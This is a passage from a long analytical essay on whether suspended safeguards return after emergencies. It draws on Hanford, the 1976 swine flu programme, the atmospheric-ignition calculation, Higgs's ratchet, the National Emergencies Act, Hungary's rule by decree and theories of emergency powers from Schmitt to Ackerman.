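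It would be unfair to blame a 1943 decision for all of that. Hanford made plutonium until the late 1980s, and most of the waste dates from the Cold War, when there was time to choose a better method. But the site kept building single-walled steel tanks until 1964. An engineer who feared a German bomb could defend such tanks as a cheap way to gain time, as long as somebody replaced them within a couple of decades.

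Some of the damage can be repaired. Workers can pump the waste out of a tank and solidify it. In 2025 trucks carried about 2,000 gallons of treated liquid waste to commercial sites in Utah and Texas, where workers mixed it into grout, a material similar to concrete. GAO estimates that grouting the rest of the less radioactive waste instead of turning it into glass could save up to $210 billion. This is a point in favour of leaving cleanup for later, because later generations sometimes find a cheaper way to do it.

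Delaying the clean-up also does harm that a cheaper method won't undo. The tanks have leaked roughly a million gallons into the soil, and some of it has reached the groundwater. Many of the taxpayers who will finish paying for the clean-up have not been born yet, while nearly all the Americans who gained most from the plutonium, those who expected to fight in 1945, are dead.

### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

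In January 1976 a new flu virus spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One soldier died. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) counts 19,000 people on the base that month, and blood tests showed that the virus had infected more than 200 of them. Apart from the death, the illness was mild. But the virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918, and Americans under 50 had no antibodies to it.

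*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) explains the odd but real basis for the deadline. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, and they had just finished the next winter's supply. Normally they would then slaughter the roosters, and restarting production would have taken several months. In March, advisers to the CDC recommended vaccinating the whole population, though one adviser wanted to make the vaccine but store it. A memo to the health secretary argued that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness", and President Gerald Ford agreed.

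Officials kept the trials, the largest anyone had run for a flu vaccine, but suspended the manufacturers' ordinary liability for harm. In January, before the outbreak, the CDC had proposed a law to compensate people injured by recommended vaccines, and an official had sent it back with the note "This is not a problem." That summer the manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government took over claims against them, and Congress gave in. Sencer and Millar think the demand convinced many people that something was wrong with the vaccine.

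The programme vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks from the start of October. Doctors then began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and causes weakness or paralysis. Most patients recover, but about one in twenty dies. *Is an Increased Risk of Developing Guillain–Barré Syndrome Associated with Seasonal Influenza* puts the normal rate at about two cases per 100,000 people a year, so officials had to work out whether vaccinated people were getting the syndrome more often. *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports that they were, with about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 450 people in all. Officials halted the programme on 16 December, by which time nobody had found the virus spreading outside Fort Dix.

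No trial could realistically have caught a harm that rare, since it would have needed 300,000 volunteers to expect even three extra cases. The CDC found it in weeks instead of decades because it had set up a system to look for side effects while the programme ran. Injured people knew whom to claim against, and the government eventually paid out roughly $90 million. Money can't undo paralysis or a death, but the means of detecting harm and compensating people were in place before anyone was injured, which was not true in the shipyards or at Hanford.

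The decision to vaccinate everyone was better than its reputation. One in twenty cases was fatal, so the vaccine killed perhaps 20 to 25 people. The flu pandemic of 1957 killed around 100,000 Americans. If vaccination could have saved 10,000 people in a similar pandemic, it was worthwhile on deaths alone as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above about 1 in 400. Sencer, who ran the CDC in 1976 and lost his job over the programme, argued thirty years later that it was better to overreact than to do too little. But the calculation compares vaccinating everyone with doing nothing, and leaves out the adviser's proposal to store the vaccine, which fell between the two.

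### Option value

In 1974 economists gave a reason to consider that proposal. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, independently showed that an irreversible step should have to meet a higher standard than a reversible one. A government that waits may learn whether the step is harmful while it can still decide against it. The benefit of keeping that choice open is called option value.

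Suppose that suspending a safeguard now gains 10 but carries a 0.5 chance of irreversible damage of 16. Acting now is worth

10 − 0.5 × 16 = 2

That is more than nothing, so the suspension passes the basic test. Now suppose the government can wait until it knows whether the damage would occur, and that the delay cuts the gain to 6. Half the time it learns that the step is harmful and abandons it, which gains nothing. Half the time it learns that the step is safe and goes ahead. Waiting is worth

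0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3

So waiting is better, even though acting now looked worthwhile. If the delay cuts the gain to 3 instead of 6, waiting is worth only 1.5 and the government should act now. The two choices are equally good when the delayed gain is 4.

Urgency therefore matters a great deal, but a mayor who uses this reasoning has to say how much of the benefit a delay would destroy. In the example, she is right to hurry only if waiting would destroy more than 60 percent of it. Repair matters too. If 4 units of money could repair the damage, acting now would be worth 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8, and there would be no reason to wait.

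Waiting is also useful only if the government learns something in time. A three-month pause in shipbuilding in 1942 would have taught the Navy nothing about asbestos, because the diseases it causes take years to appear. The Navy already knew enough to hand out masks, which did not require a pause.

Sometimes officials have to act to keep a choice open. In March 1976, slaughtering the roosters needed to fertilize eggs for the swine flu vaccine would have ended any chance of having it by autumn. Ordering the vaccine cost money but didn't commit anyone to using it. Injections could not be undone, and by October officials had seen eight months pass without an outbreak outside Fort Dix.

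Edwin Kilbourne, the virologist whose laboratory produced the vaccine strain, defended immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. There was a serious argument for it, since a new flu can cross a country in weeks and the programme took ten weeks to reach about a fifth of Americans. On that view, stockpiled vaccine would have reached people too late to do much good. But the chance of a pandemic fell with each month that the virus did not appear, so the case for vaccinating people at once was weaker in October than in March. The government could have kept paying for a stockpile and for monitoring of new cases. Sencer and Millar concede that making the programme a presidential initiative made it harder to modify or stop.

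### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project left Hanford's waste for later, but it considered some dangers early. In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic bomb would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that each fusion would release enough energy to cause more, until the whole atmosphere burned.

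Hans Bethe quickly dismissed the idea that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who oversaw much of the bomb research, was more worried. He later told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. He thought this risk was a reason to stop, even though he believed at the time that Germany might get the bomb first.

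During the war, Konopinski and Teller studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a secret Los Alamos report in August 1946, a year after the first test. Very hot air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse, and loses it when its electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air around it. The reaction can spread only if the hot air gains more energy than it loses.

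Where the three physicists lacked measurements, they chose the more dangerous assumption. For example, they supposed that at high energies nitrogen nuclei would react every time they collided, much more often than anyone expected. Even then, the fireball would lose more energy than the reactions released at every temperature. The two came closest at over 100 billion degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times as large, and no bomb under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. In a fireball big enough to matter, the radiation would also carry off extra energy by colliding with hot electrons on its way out.

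They called it "unreasonable to expect" that the reaction could spread, but admitted a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They wanted more work done because so few experiments supported their figures. In October 1945 Teller had told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because before the test they had been extrapolating further from known facts. Bethe, however, recalled in a 1991 interview that Konopinski had shown the idea to be "incredibly impossible". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that physicists had ruled it out before the test in July 1945, when Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would wipe out all life. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated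 that no explosion could set off a spreading nuclear fire in the earth's air or oceans.

A few theorists spent some of their time checking whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere while everyone else went on building the bomb, so the check delayed nothing. Ignition was the one danger in the project whose damage nobody could have repaired afterwards. The physicists were right to treat it differently from the radioactive waste, which they could at least store.

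The people who judged the risk were also building the bomb, which was an obvious weakness in their method. There is little sign that they took the question to the country's civilian leaders. In early 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who had not worked on the calculation, heard about plans to explode a bomb under water and asked whether it might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He wrote that, to an outsider, the argument for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. Los Alamos forwarded his letter to General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, and the underwater test went ahead that July.

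## Whether suspended safeguards return

People can sometimes repair the harm from suspending a safeguard once. But if officials never restore the safeguard, every later project can do the same harm again. In the flood town, the expected cost was 20 for one levee without a survey and 200 for ten. Let r be the chance that the town restores the survey rule after the flood. The expected cost is then

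C = 20r + 200(1 − r)

By the basic test, suspending the rule is worthwhile only if 100p is greater than C, where p is the chance of a flood and C is the expected loss from the suspension. If p is 0.6, the council should agree only if r, the chance that the rule returns, is above about 0.78. If r is 0.5, C is 110, so the suspension is not worthwhile even if the flood is certain.

The mayor may sincerely promise to bring the rule back, but she may not be in office when the time comes. The record of earlier promises is a better guide than her sincerity to how likely the rule is to return.

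### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known reason to doubt such promises in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He found that the American government grew suddenly in the great crises of the twentieth century, above all the two world wars and the Depression, and shrank afterwards, but not all the way. This is the ratchet effect, the tendency of powers taken in a crisis to shrink afterwards, but not to their earlier level. Higgs divided each episode into five stages, which the railways went through during and after the First World War:

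1. Normality before the crisis. Private companies ran the railways, and a federal commission could cap their rates.
2. Expansion. In December 1917, with freight trains jammed on their way to the eastern ports, President Woodrow Wilson took the railways over.
3. Maturity. The government ran them as a single system and set rates and wages.
4. Retrenchment. The owners got their railways back on 1 March 1920.
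5. Normality after the crisis. Under the Transportation Act of 1920, the commission could also set minimum rates, and companies needed its permission to build a line, abandon one or issue shares.

The government was already growing before each crisis, so Higgs compared its later size with the size it would have reached at the old rate of growth. Suppose a town's flood office has 10 staff and hires one more each year. A flood raises the number to 40, and four years later it has fallen to 16. Without the flood it would have been 14, so the ratchet accounts for only two of the six added jobs. Higgs also required the gap to last, because if it closed over the next decade, the crisis would have had only a temporary effect.

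Higgs asked why governments take new powers in a crisis when they could raise taxes and buy what they need. He answered that a tax shows citizens what a policy costs, while conscription and price controls hide much of the cost. Other scholars had argued that these powers don't shrink all the way back because of the officials who run the new agencies and the businesses that profit from them. Higgs thought this was only part of the explanation, because a crisis also changes what people believe. They live under controls for a few years, find that the worst warnings were wrong, and come to accept what they would once have resisted.

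Higgs was writing about governments that gain power, but a long-term safeguard is often itself a government power, such as the power to delay a mine until someone has studied the groundwater. Suspending that safeguard reduces the government's power. Both explanations still apply, though. Mining companies will defend a 14-day review once they have had one, and after a few years without a visible disaster the longer review may look pointless. Those years are weak evidence of safety, because some harms take much longer to appear, as with asbestos in the shipyards.

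### Doubts about the ratchet

In *Accommodating Emergencies*, the law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003) argue that courts should relax constitutional limits in an emergency. They respond to the worry that the limits would stay relaxed by arguing that nobody has shown this generally happens.

Opponents of the ratchet theory, which holds that liberties suspended in an emergency don't fully return, mainly object that it lacks a mechanism. A ratchet has a catch that lets its wheel turn only one way, but in politics the legislature, courts and voters who allowed a measure can usually also end it, and a group that profits from the measure often faces another that loses money from it. History doesn't fit a simple ratchet either. If every war had permanently removed some liberty, Americans would have much less of it now than in 1800, but courts protect speech far more strongly today than in 1918,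 when the government was jailing critics of the war.

Posner and Vermeule also raise the possibility of a "libertarian ratchet", in which an emergency leaves people with more protection than before. One example came in 1971, when Congress barred the government from detaining citizens without an act of Congress, partly because Japanese Americans had campaigned for the change.

Some emergency measures may deserve to last, as the 55 mph speed limit arguably did. Posner and Vermeule (2004) suggest that people may support stricter security after an attack simply because they have recalculated the costs. Vermeule (2008) adds that a president's powers usually grow in an emergency, and that the question is whether they grow more than rational legislators would allow.

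These are good arguments against the claim that every emergency works like a ratchet. Higgs's own point about trends weakens the historical argument, though, since liberty may have grown since 1800 and still be smaller than it would have been without the wars. And even if there is no general mechanism, particular laws can work like ratchets. The United States, for example, has a law that takes one signature to invoke and hundreds of votes to end.

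### What happens to democracies under emergency rule

Comparisons between countries can show whether emergencies tend to leave lasting damage. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to become less democratic under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if 4 in 100 democracies would otherwise have declined, 7 in 100 would decline under a state of emergency. The first edition of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59 percent, so the estimate depends on the method of analysis.

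Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, studied terrorism in 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. Governments were more likely to declare an emergency after more attacks, and generally became substantially more repressive once they had. They were less likely to declare one in an election year, presumably because they expected voters to dislike it.

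Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, collected 853 declarations of emergency and judged 115 of them, about 13 percent, unlawful. They counted an emergency as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, violated the constitution while it lasted, or kept it going longer than the constitution allowed. Unlawful emergencies were more common under autocrats than under democratic governments, and after political turmoil than after natural disasters. The 13 percent does not measure how often emergencies outlast their cause, because it includes some that were unlawful from the first day and leaves out unnecessary ones that governments lawfully renewed.

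These figures do not by themselves show that emergencies cause the damage, because leaders who want more power may declare more emergencies. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 leaders are ambitious, and that democracy declines under 20 percent of them and 5 percent of the others, whether or not they declare an emergency. If 40 percent of the ambitious leaders and 10 percent of the others declare one, democracy declines under 12.5 percent of the leaders who declare emergencies and about 7 percent of those who do not, even though the emergencies have no effect.

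| | Ambitious leaders | Ordinary leaders | Declines | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 80 | 80 | 16 + 4 = 20 | 12.5% |
| No emergency | 120 | 720 | 24 + 36 = 60 | 7.1% |

In this example, democracy is 75 percent more likely to decline under an emergency (12.5 ÷ 7.14 = 1.75), even though the emergencies don't cause the decline. A war or a recession could produce a similar pattern by causing both the emergency and the decline. Researchers can adjust for a recession, but ambition is much harder to measure. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged the problem in their first edition by comparing a state of emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make it worse.

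Case studies have the same difficulty. The Israel Democracy Institute examined five stable democracies that later declined and found that emergency powers and talk of urgency had helped leaders weaken democracy. Because the study covered only countries that had declined, it can't show how many others declared emergencies and recovered.

Some evidence suggests that opportunity matters as well as ambition. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, report from their earlier work that governments declare more emergencies where the constitution makes them easier to declare. Most leaders inherit their constitution, so this pattern is harder to explain by ambition alone. But strict rules can push governments towards other tools. In 2020 Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees on Covid-19 without declaring a state of emergency.

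If ambitious leaders declare more emergencies than others do, a mayor's declaration gives the council a reason to look harder at the mayor before trusting them, even if emergency powers themselves do no damage.

### The National Emergencies Act

In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force. Franklin Roosevelt had declared the oldest in March 1933 to deal with a run on the banks. Together, the four emergencies kept in effect about 470 legal provisions that gave presidents extra powers.

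Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to end these emergencies and limit future ones. A president now has to name the laws he intends to use, and an emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Originally, the Act also let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority in each house, without the president's signature.

In 1983 the Supreme Court removed Congress's power to end an emergency without the president's consent. The ruling came in an immigration case, in which the House of Representatives had used a similar power to overrule an official decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can't change anyone's legal rights unless it sends the measure to the president, who may veto it. Congress amended the National Emergencies Act in 1985 to comply. If the president vetoes a resolution ending his emergency, Congress now needs two-thirds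 of each house to override him.

If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so a president with 34 loyal senators can renew an emergency every year of his term. Kranz quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch, who called the arrangement "a one-way ratchet". In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the votes to override him.

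Every year since 1979, presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared during the Iran hostage crisis. Most of the emergencies in force support sanctions on foreigners, so few American voters notice them. Congress had more success in ending the Covid-19 national emergency, which affected everyone. President Biden signed the resolution in April 2023, although his administration had opposed it, and the emergency ended about a month earlier than he had planned.

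### Europe's fast permits

The EU's temporary rules on renewable energy permits had a firmer end date. In December 2022, during the gas crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, national ministers adopted Regulation 2022/2577 for 18 months. They used a treaty article for severe supply problems that does not require the European Parliament's consent. According to EUR-Lex's *Accelerating the deployment of renewable energy*, the regulation presumed renewable energy projects to be in the overriding public interest, so they faced a simpler test under some environmental laws. It exempted solar panels on buildings and other structures from environmental impact assessments and gave authorities three months to decide on permits for them.

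The regulation required a review within a year, which the European Commission delivered in its *Report from the Commission to the Council* (2023). Gas prices had fallen from a peak of over €300 per megawatt-hour to about €50, still more than twice the price before the crisis. Europe had added more solar capacity in the first nine months of 2023 than in all of 2022. But the Commission conceded that it could not tell how much of the increase the regulation had caused, since high energy prices and subsidies had also encouraged people to build.

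Ministers from 11 countries asked for the emergency rules to continue "as long as necessary". The EU extended some of them to 30 June 2025 and let the others expire. By then, a permanent directive adopted in October 2023 had made many of the faster procedures permanent, but not the most exceptional ones. The Commission had proposed much of that directive before the emergency regulation existed, so the regulation can't be the only reason for the permanent change.

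In June 2025 Eurelectric, SPE and Wind Europe (2025), which represent electricity, solar and wind companies, warned in a letter about the expiry of the regulation's remaining rules. The rules lapsed anyway, but a year later national ministers agreed their position on a new directive. The preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists "several important measures" from the regulation that had ceased to apply and were missing from permanent law. The new directive would expand the priority for renewable projects and reduce or waive environmental assessments for some wind farms that replace old turbines on the same site.

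The preamble now justifies these measures with climate targets for 2030 and 2050 and permitting that can take up to nine years, rather than a shortage of gas. These are ordinary reasons to change a rule, and this time the European Parliament has to agree, so the change is much less troubling than an emergency measure that quietly stays in force. But legislators learned less from the temporary period than they could have. It lasted 30 months, but the Commission's early review could not separate the effect of the faster permits from everything else.

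### Rule by decree in Hungary

Hungary's constitution provides for a "state of danger", which lets the government make law by decree and override acts of parliament. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government declared one in March 2020 because of Covid-19, and parliament soon let him rule by decree with no time limit. One of his ministers said that year that it would "end sooner than in most European countries", according to Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026). The state of danger lasted six years, apart from a brief interruption, and in May 2022 the government changed its justification to the war in neighbouring Ukraine.

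By then the rules did include an expiry date. Telex's *Hungarian parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025) explains that Parliament could extend the state of danger by at most 180 days at a time. But Orbán's coalition held two-thirds of the seats and approved each extension. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026) calls the requirement for parliamentary authorisation largely illusory.

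Many of the decrees had no obvious connection to Ukraine. The European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026) lists one that stopped banks from removing cash machines and others that changed bankruptcy rules. A February 2026 decree terminated lawsuits that Budapest and other towns had brought against a levy they had to pay to the state. Courts rarely blocked the decrees. The Constitutional Court considered 24 challenges to emergency decrees in 2025, rejecting nine on formal grounds and dropping the other 15 because the government had already repealed the rule in question. It annulled the parts of the February decree that dealt with the lawsuits, but only on 6 May 2026, three and a half weeks after Orbán had lost an election.

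The winner, Péter Magyar of the Tisza party, asked the outgoing government to extend the state of danger to 31 May. At least 160 decrees were still in force and would all have lapsed with it, and he wanted time to sort through them. The government refused. At its first sitting, on 9 May, the new parliament turned the decrees into ordinary law by 190 votes to 6, bypassing the standard procedure, as XpatLoop's *State of Emergency in Hungary Continues* (2026) reports. The state of danger expired on 13 May.

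The new law kept a cap on fuel prices, limits on shops' profit margins and a pause on loan payments for some farmers. It marked some rules as transitional but gave no duration for the others, according to Deloitte's *Emergency decrees*. The previous parliament had already written many decrees into law in 2025.

Magyar's problem suggests a mechanism that Posner and Vermeule's objection overlooks. After six years, farmers and shops had made plans around the decrees, so even a government that disliked rule by decree had good reason not to cancel 160 of them overnight. Each renewal also made the next one easier to justify. This mechanism does not depend on ambitious leaders or a scheming bureaucracy.

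Hungary also gives reason for caution about the 75 percent figure. Orbán had been weakening courts and the press since 2010, ten years before the first state of danger, so the emergency was at least partly a symptom of that decline. The emergency also did not prevent him from losing an election held under it.

An older emergency, the "crisis situation caused by mass immigration" that Hungary has been in since 2016, survived the change of government. In September 2026 Magyar's government extended it to 31 December, although Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) finds that the conditions that could justify it are absent. Euronews' *A migrációs vészhelyzet kivezetése lehet az uniós bírság megoldása* (2026) reports that ending it could be the key to lifting an EU fine of €1 million a day. The emergency most directly harms asylum seekers, who can't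 vote in Hungary.

### Why rationing ended

Plenty of emergency measures do end, though some take much longer than others:

| Measure | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| American petrol rationing | May 1942 | August 1945 |
| American sugar rationing | Spring 1942 | June 1947 |
| British identity cards | September 1939 | February 1952 |
| British food rationing | January 1940 | July 1954 |
| England's Covid-19 restrictions | March 2020 | February 2022 |

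The United States ended petrol rationing the day after Japan's surrender. Britain was short of food and foreign currency, and rationing there continued for nine years after the war. In 1946 the government began to ration bread, which it had not done during the war. Housewives organised against the queues, and the Conservatives won the 1951 election after promising to end controls.

The police had got used to asking for identity cards, and in December 1950 a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his. He lost his case, but the Lord Chief Justice criticised the police for using a wartime law for routine checks, and the government scrapped the cards a few months later.

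Expiry dates explain only some of these endings. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers lapsed on time. Hungary's state of danger and the 90-day orders for the Campbell coal plant in Michigan also had expiry dates, but both measures were extended. An expiry date does very little to end a measure if the people who want it can renew it themselves. It works better when someone else has to agree, or when renewal would be unpopular.

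Rationing and lockdowns were unpopular because nearly everyone felt them every day. A small group of organised opponents can also create pressure to end an emergency measure. After the First World War, Congress imposed emergency rent control in Washington, DC, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1921. Landlords kept suing, and in 1924 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Court that a law that depends on an emergency can cease to operate when the facts change. *Holmes on Emergencies* calls this ex post sunsetting, meaning that a court ends the measure, rather than an expiry date set in advance.

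Rationing is a poor guide to whether suspended long-term safeguards return. People pushed to end rationing because it was a daily burden. Suspending a soil survey or an environmental review saves some people time and money, and they are the most likely to lobby to keep it suspended.

A 2008 American law generally requires doctors to examine patients in person before prescribing controlled drugs, such as opioids and some stimulants, over the internet. Congress passed it after a teenager, Ryan Haight, died from painkillers he had bought online. In March 2020 the Drug Enforcement Administration waived the requirement because patients could not safely visit clinics. Shops and schools reopened long before the public health emergency ended in May 2023, because everyone could see that they were closed, but the agency has extended the waiver several times since the emergency ended. Patients who live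 far from a clinic and people being treated for opioid addiction have a strong case for keeping the waiver, and companies that prescribe online want to keep it too.

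## Who decides that there is an emergency

The Drug Enforcement Administration waived the rule on online prescribing, and it also decides, with the health department, whether the waiver continues. Orbán's coalition likewise decided whether its own state of danger would continue. Most constitutions make this possible. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, 81 percent of constitutions with emergency provisions in 2017 let the head of state declare an emergency, up from 59 percent in 1950. Only 56 percent require anyone else to approve the declaration.

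There is a practical reason to let a president or a mayor declare an emergency, since they hear the reports first and can act within hours. But a declaration gives them more power, and they often hold evidence that nobody else can see. Opposition politicians and judges gain less from a false alarm, but they know less and act later.

### Making an issue a matter of survival

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes how an issue becomes an emergency, a process it calls securitisation. A speaker claims that something people value, such as a state or a way of life, faces a threat to its existence and that ordinary procedures are too slow to save it. If the audience accepts the claim, the issue leaves ordinary politics, where people bargain and weigh trade-offs, and leaders may break rules that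 normally bind them. If the audience doesn't accept it, the speaker has only attempted securitisation.

Securitisation theory is close to Rubenstein's account of emergency claims, but focuses more on what happens after the audience agrees. The price of petrol is normally a matter for markets and budgets. Once the audience accepts it as a matter of national survival, a tribe that asks for more than a week to comment on a uranium mine can look like an obstacle to the country's defence. For that reason, Wæver generally preferred to move issues back into ordinary politics.

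By design, the theory does not address whether the threat exists. The imaginary Soviet missiles of 1960 and the German army across the Channel in 1940 both count as successful securitisations, so a town council can't use the theory to decide whether to believe its mayor. The theory does explain why councils so rarely do the calculation the basic test requires, since any loss looks small next to the survival of the town.

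### Schmitt's exception

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, gave the best-known argument that one person must have the last word. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception", begins his *Political Theology* (1922), in the translation quoted by Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*. Modern constitutions don't name a sovereign, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* explains, and many legal theorists had tried to do without the idea. Schmitt thought they could not, for these reasons:

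1. Legal rules assume normal conditions.
2. Nobody can list in advance every way in which those conditions might break down, or everything that officials might then have to do.
3. So no rule can settle whether a particular crisis is an exception to the rules.
4. Somebody has to settle it, and that person stands above the rules, because he can suspend them.

The second step is right, because a constitution can't list every emergency in advance. A rule that suspends soil surveys only when a river gauge passes five metres would not cover a cracked dam. But the fourth step does not follow. A constitution that can't define an emergency can still name who declares one, bar that person from using the emergency powers, and set a date when those powers end.

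In the Roman Republic, as Ackerman describes, the Senate could ask the two consuls, Rome's chief executives, to appoint a dictator in a crisis. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator depended on the Senate for money and had to leave within six months. Rome named about ninety dictators over three hundred years, and none stayed past the limit. Schmitt could reply that the limits held only while nobody powerful wanted to break them, since Sulla and Julius Caesar later took the title without the six-month limit.

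Germany's history is closer to Schmitt's account. Article 48 of the 1919 constitution let the president rule by decree in an emergency, and parliament could cancel the decrees. When parliament did so in July 1930, President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved it and reissued them. In February 1933, after a fire at the parliament building, Hitler's government used Article 48 to suspend civil rights, and the decree stayed in force until 1945. Constitution writers have learned a little from this. No emergency provisions adopted before 1950 explicitly banned dissolving the legislature during an emergency, while 15 percent of those in force in 2017 did.

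The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben took the 1933 decree as a warning about democracies too. In *State of Exception* (2003) he argued that governments had turned temporary suspension into a normal way of ruling. Hungary's six years of decrees fit that description well. But Agamben relied too heavily on this argument in February 2020, when he published an essay that called the Covid-19 epidemic an invention. Weeks later, army lorries were carrying coffins out of Bergamo. Italy ended its state of emergency in March 2022. Agamben had good grounds to doubt that governments would restore the safeguards they suspended, but he treated them as grounds to doubt the threat itself, even though a government can exploit a real danger.

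### Limits written in advance

Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist, thought that democracies had survived two world wars by temporarily concentrating power and would have to do it again. His *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) set eleven conditions for doing so. Whoever will use the powers must not decide whether they are needed or when they end. Officials must change rules no more than the crisis requires, make no change permanent, and answer afterwards for what they did.

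Most constitutions today fail the first of those conditions because they let a head of state declare the emergency. It is unclear who would enforce the others. People usually disagree about whether a measure goes further than necessary, so Rossiter's list is mainly useful as advice to leaders who already want to behave well.

Ackerman, a Yale law professor writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, replaced the advice with a voting rule. He thinks that terrorism rarely threatens the existence of a stable democracy. In his view, emergency powers are there to reassure a frightened public and prevent a second attack, which should take months at most. He would make each extension harder to pass than the one before:

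| Stage | Approval needed | Votes in a 100-seat senate |
|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | None | 0 |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 51 |
| Next two months | 60 percent | 60 |
| Next two months | 70 percent | 70 |
| Each later two months | 80 percent | 80 |

At the last stage, 21 senators could end an emergency, whereas the National Emergencies Act requires 67 if the president objects.

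Ackerman also deals with the problem of hidden evidence. Opposition parties would hold most seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, which would get complete and immediate access to government documents. The majority would choose each chair from three opposition nominees. Every extension would come with a report to the whole legislature, in secret if necessary, and a public inquiry would follow the emergency.

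Such a committee makes an alarm more informative. In the earlier example, an alarm from a forecaster who owned the bulldozers raised the chance of a flood only from 10 percent to about 14. Suppose the opposition sees the evidence too, and backs the alarm in 80 percent of the years with a flood and 20 percent of those without. If both agree, the chance is

(0.143 × 0.8) / (0.143 × 0.8 + 0.857 × 0.2) ≈ 0.40

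Under Ackerman's rule, the two-thirds of seats that Orbán's coalition held would have been too few to extend its emergency powers after about five months. But two-thirds was also enough to amend Hungary's constitution, so Orbán could have abolished the rule. Ackerman concedes that a constitutional amendment has no chance in the United States and proposes an ordinary statute, which a panicking Congress could quickly repeal. In a long war, the rule might also let 21 senators end powers that the other 79 rightly thought necessary.

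Others reject the idea of a separate constitution for emergencies. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, complain about the "talk of leaving the Constitution behind" at the time. Ackerman acknowledges a related risk, that officials with emergency powers will use them in moderate crises.

### Breaking the law openly

Oren Gross, a law professor, proposed in 2003 that the law should make no exceptions for emergencies. Under his proposal, an official who believes a disaster requires breaking the law may do so, but must say so publicly. Voters or their representatives then decide whether to approve the act or punish it. The official can't know beforehand what they will decide, which is a good reason not to break the law lightly.

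The researchers in Seattle who tested flu-study swabs for coronavirus without approval told health officials what they had found, and few people today would punish them. Their act did not change the law for anyone else, but a court that stretches the law to approve an emergency measure sets a precedent, as the Supreme Court did when it ruled against Fred Korematsu.

Ackerman answers that officials who treat lawbreaking as a virtue may stir up more panic to keep public support. Approval afterwards also does little to protect unpopular people. In March 1942, a month after Roosevelt's order, Congress made it a crime to disobey the army's restrictions on Japanese Americans, and it did so with almost no debate. If the army had openly broken the law and then asked for forgiveness, it would almost certainly have been forgiven.

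### Deferring to the executive

Posner and Vermeule would leave the decision with the executive, where it usually is. They assume that courts defer more to the government in an emergency because this lets the executive act quickly and decisively. Deference also lets the executive violate rights, but on their view violations that are intolerable in normal times can be tolerable when the stakes are higher. In terms of the basic test, L has risen and C has not, so more suspensions pass. Judges, on this view, are bad at estimating either number in a crisis, so they should almost always accept the government's judgment if it has some rational basis.

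Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule's *Terror in the Balance* (2007) answers three common worries about emergencies: that governments panic, that majorities shift the burden onto minorities, and that emergency powers grow and do not shrink back afterwards. *Foolish Deference*, a critical review from the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, calls these answers cogent but suggests that they involve some sleight of hand.

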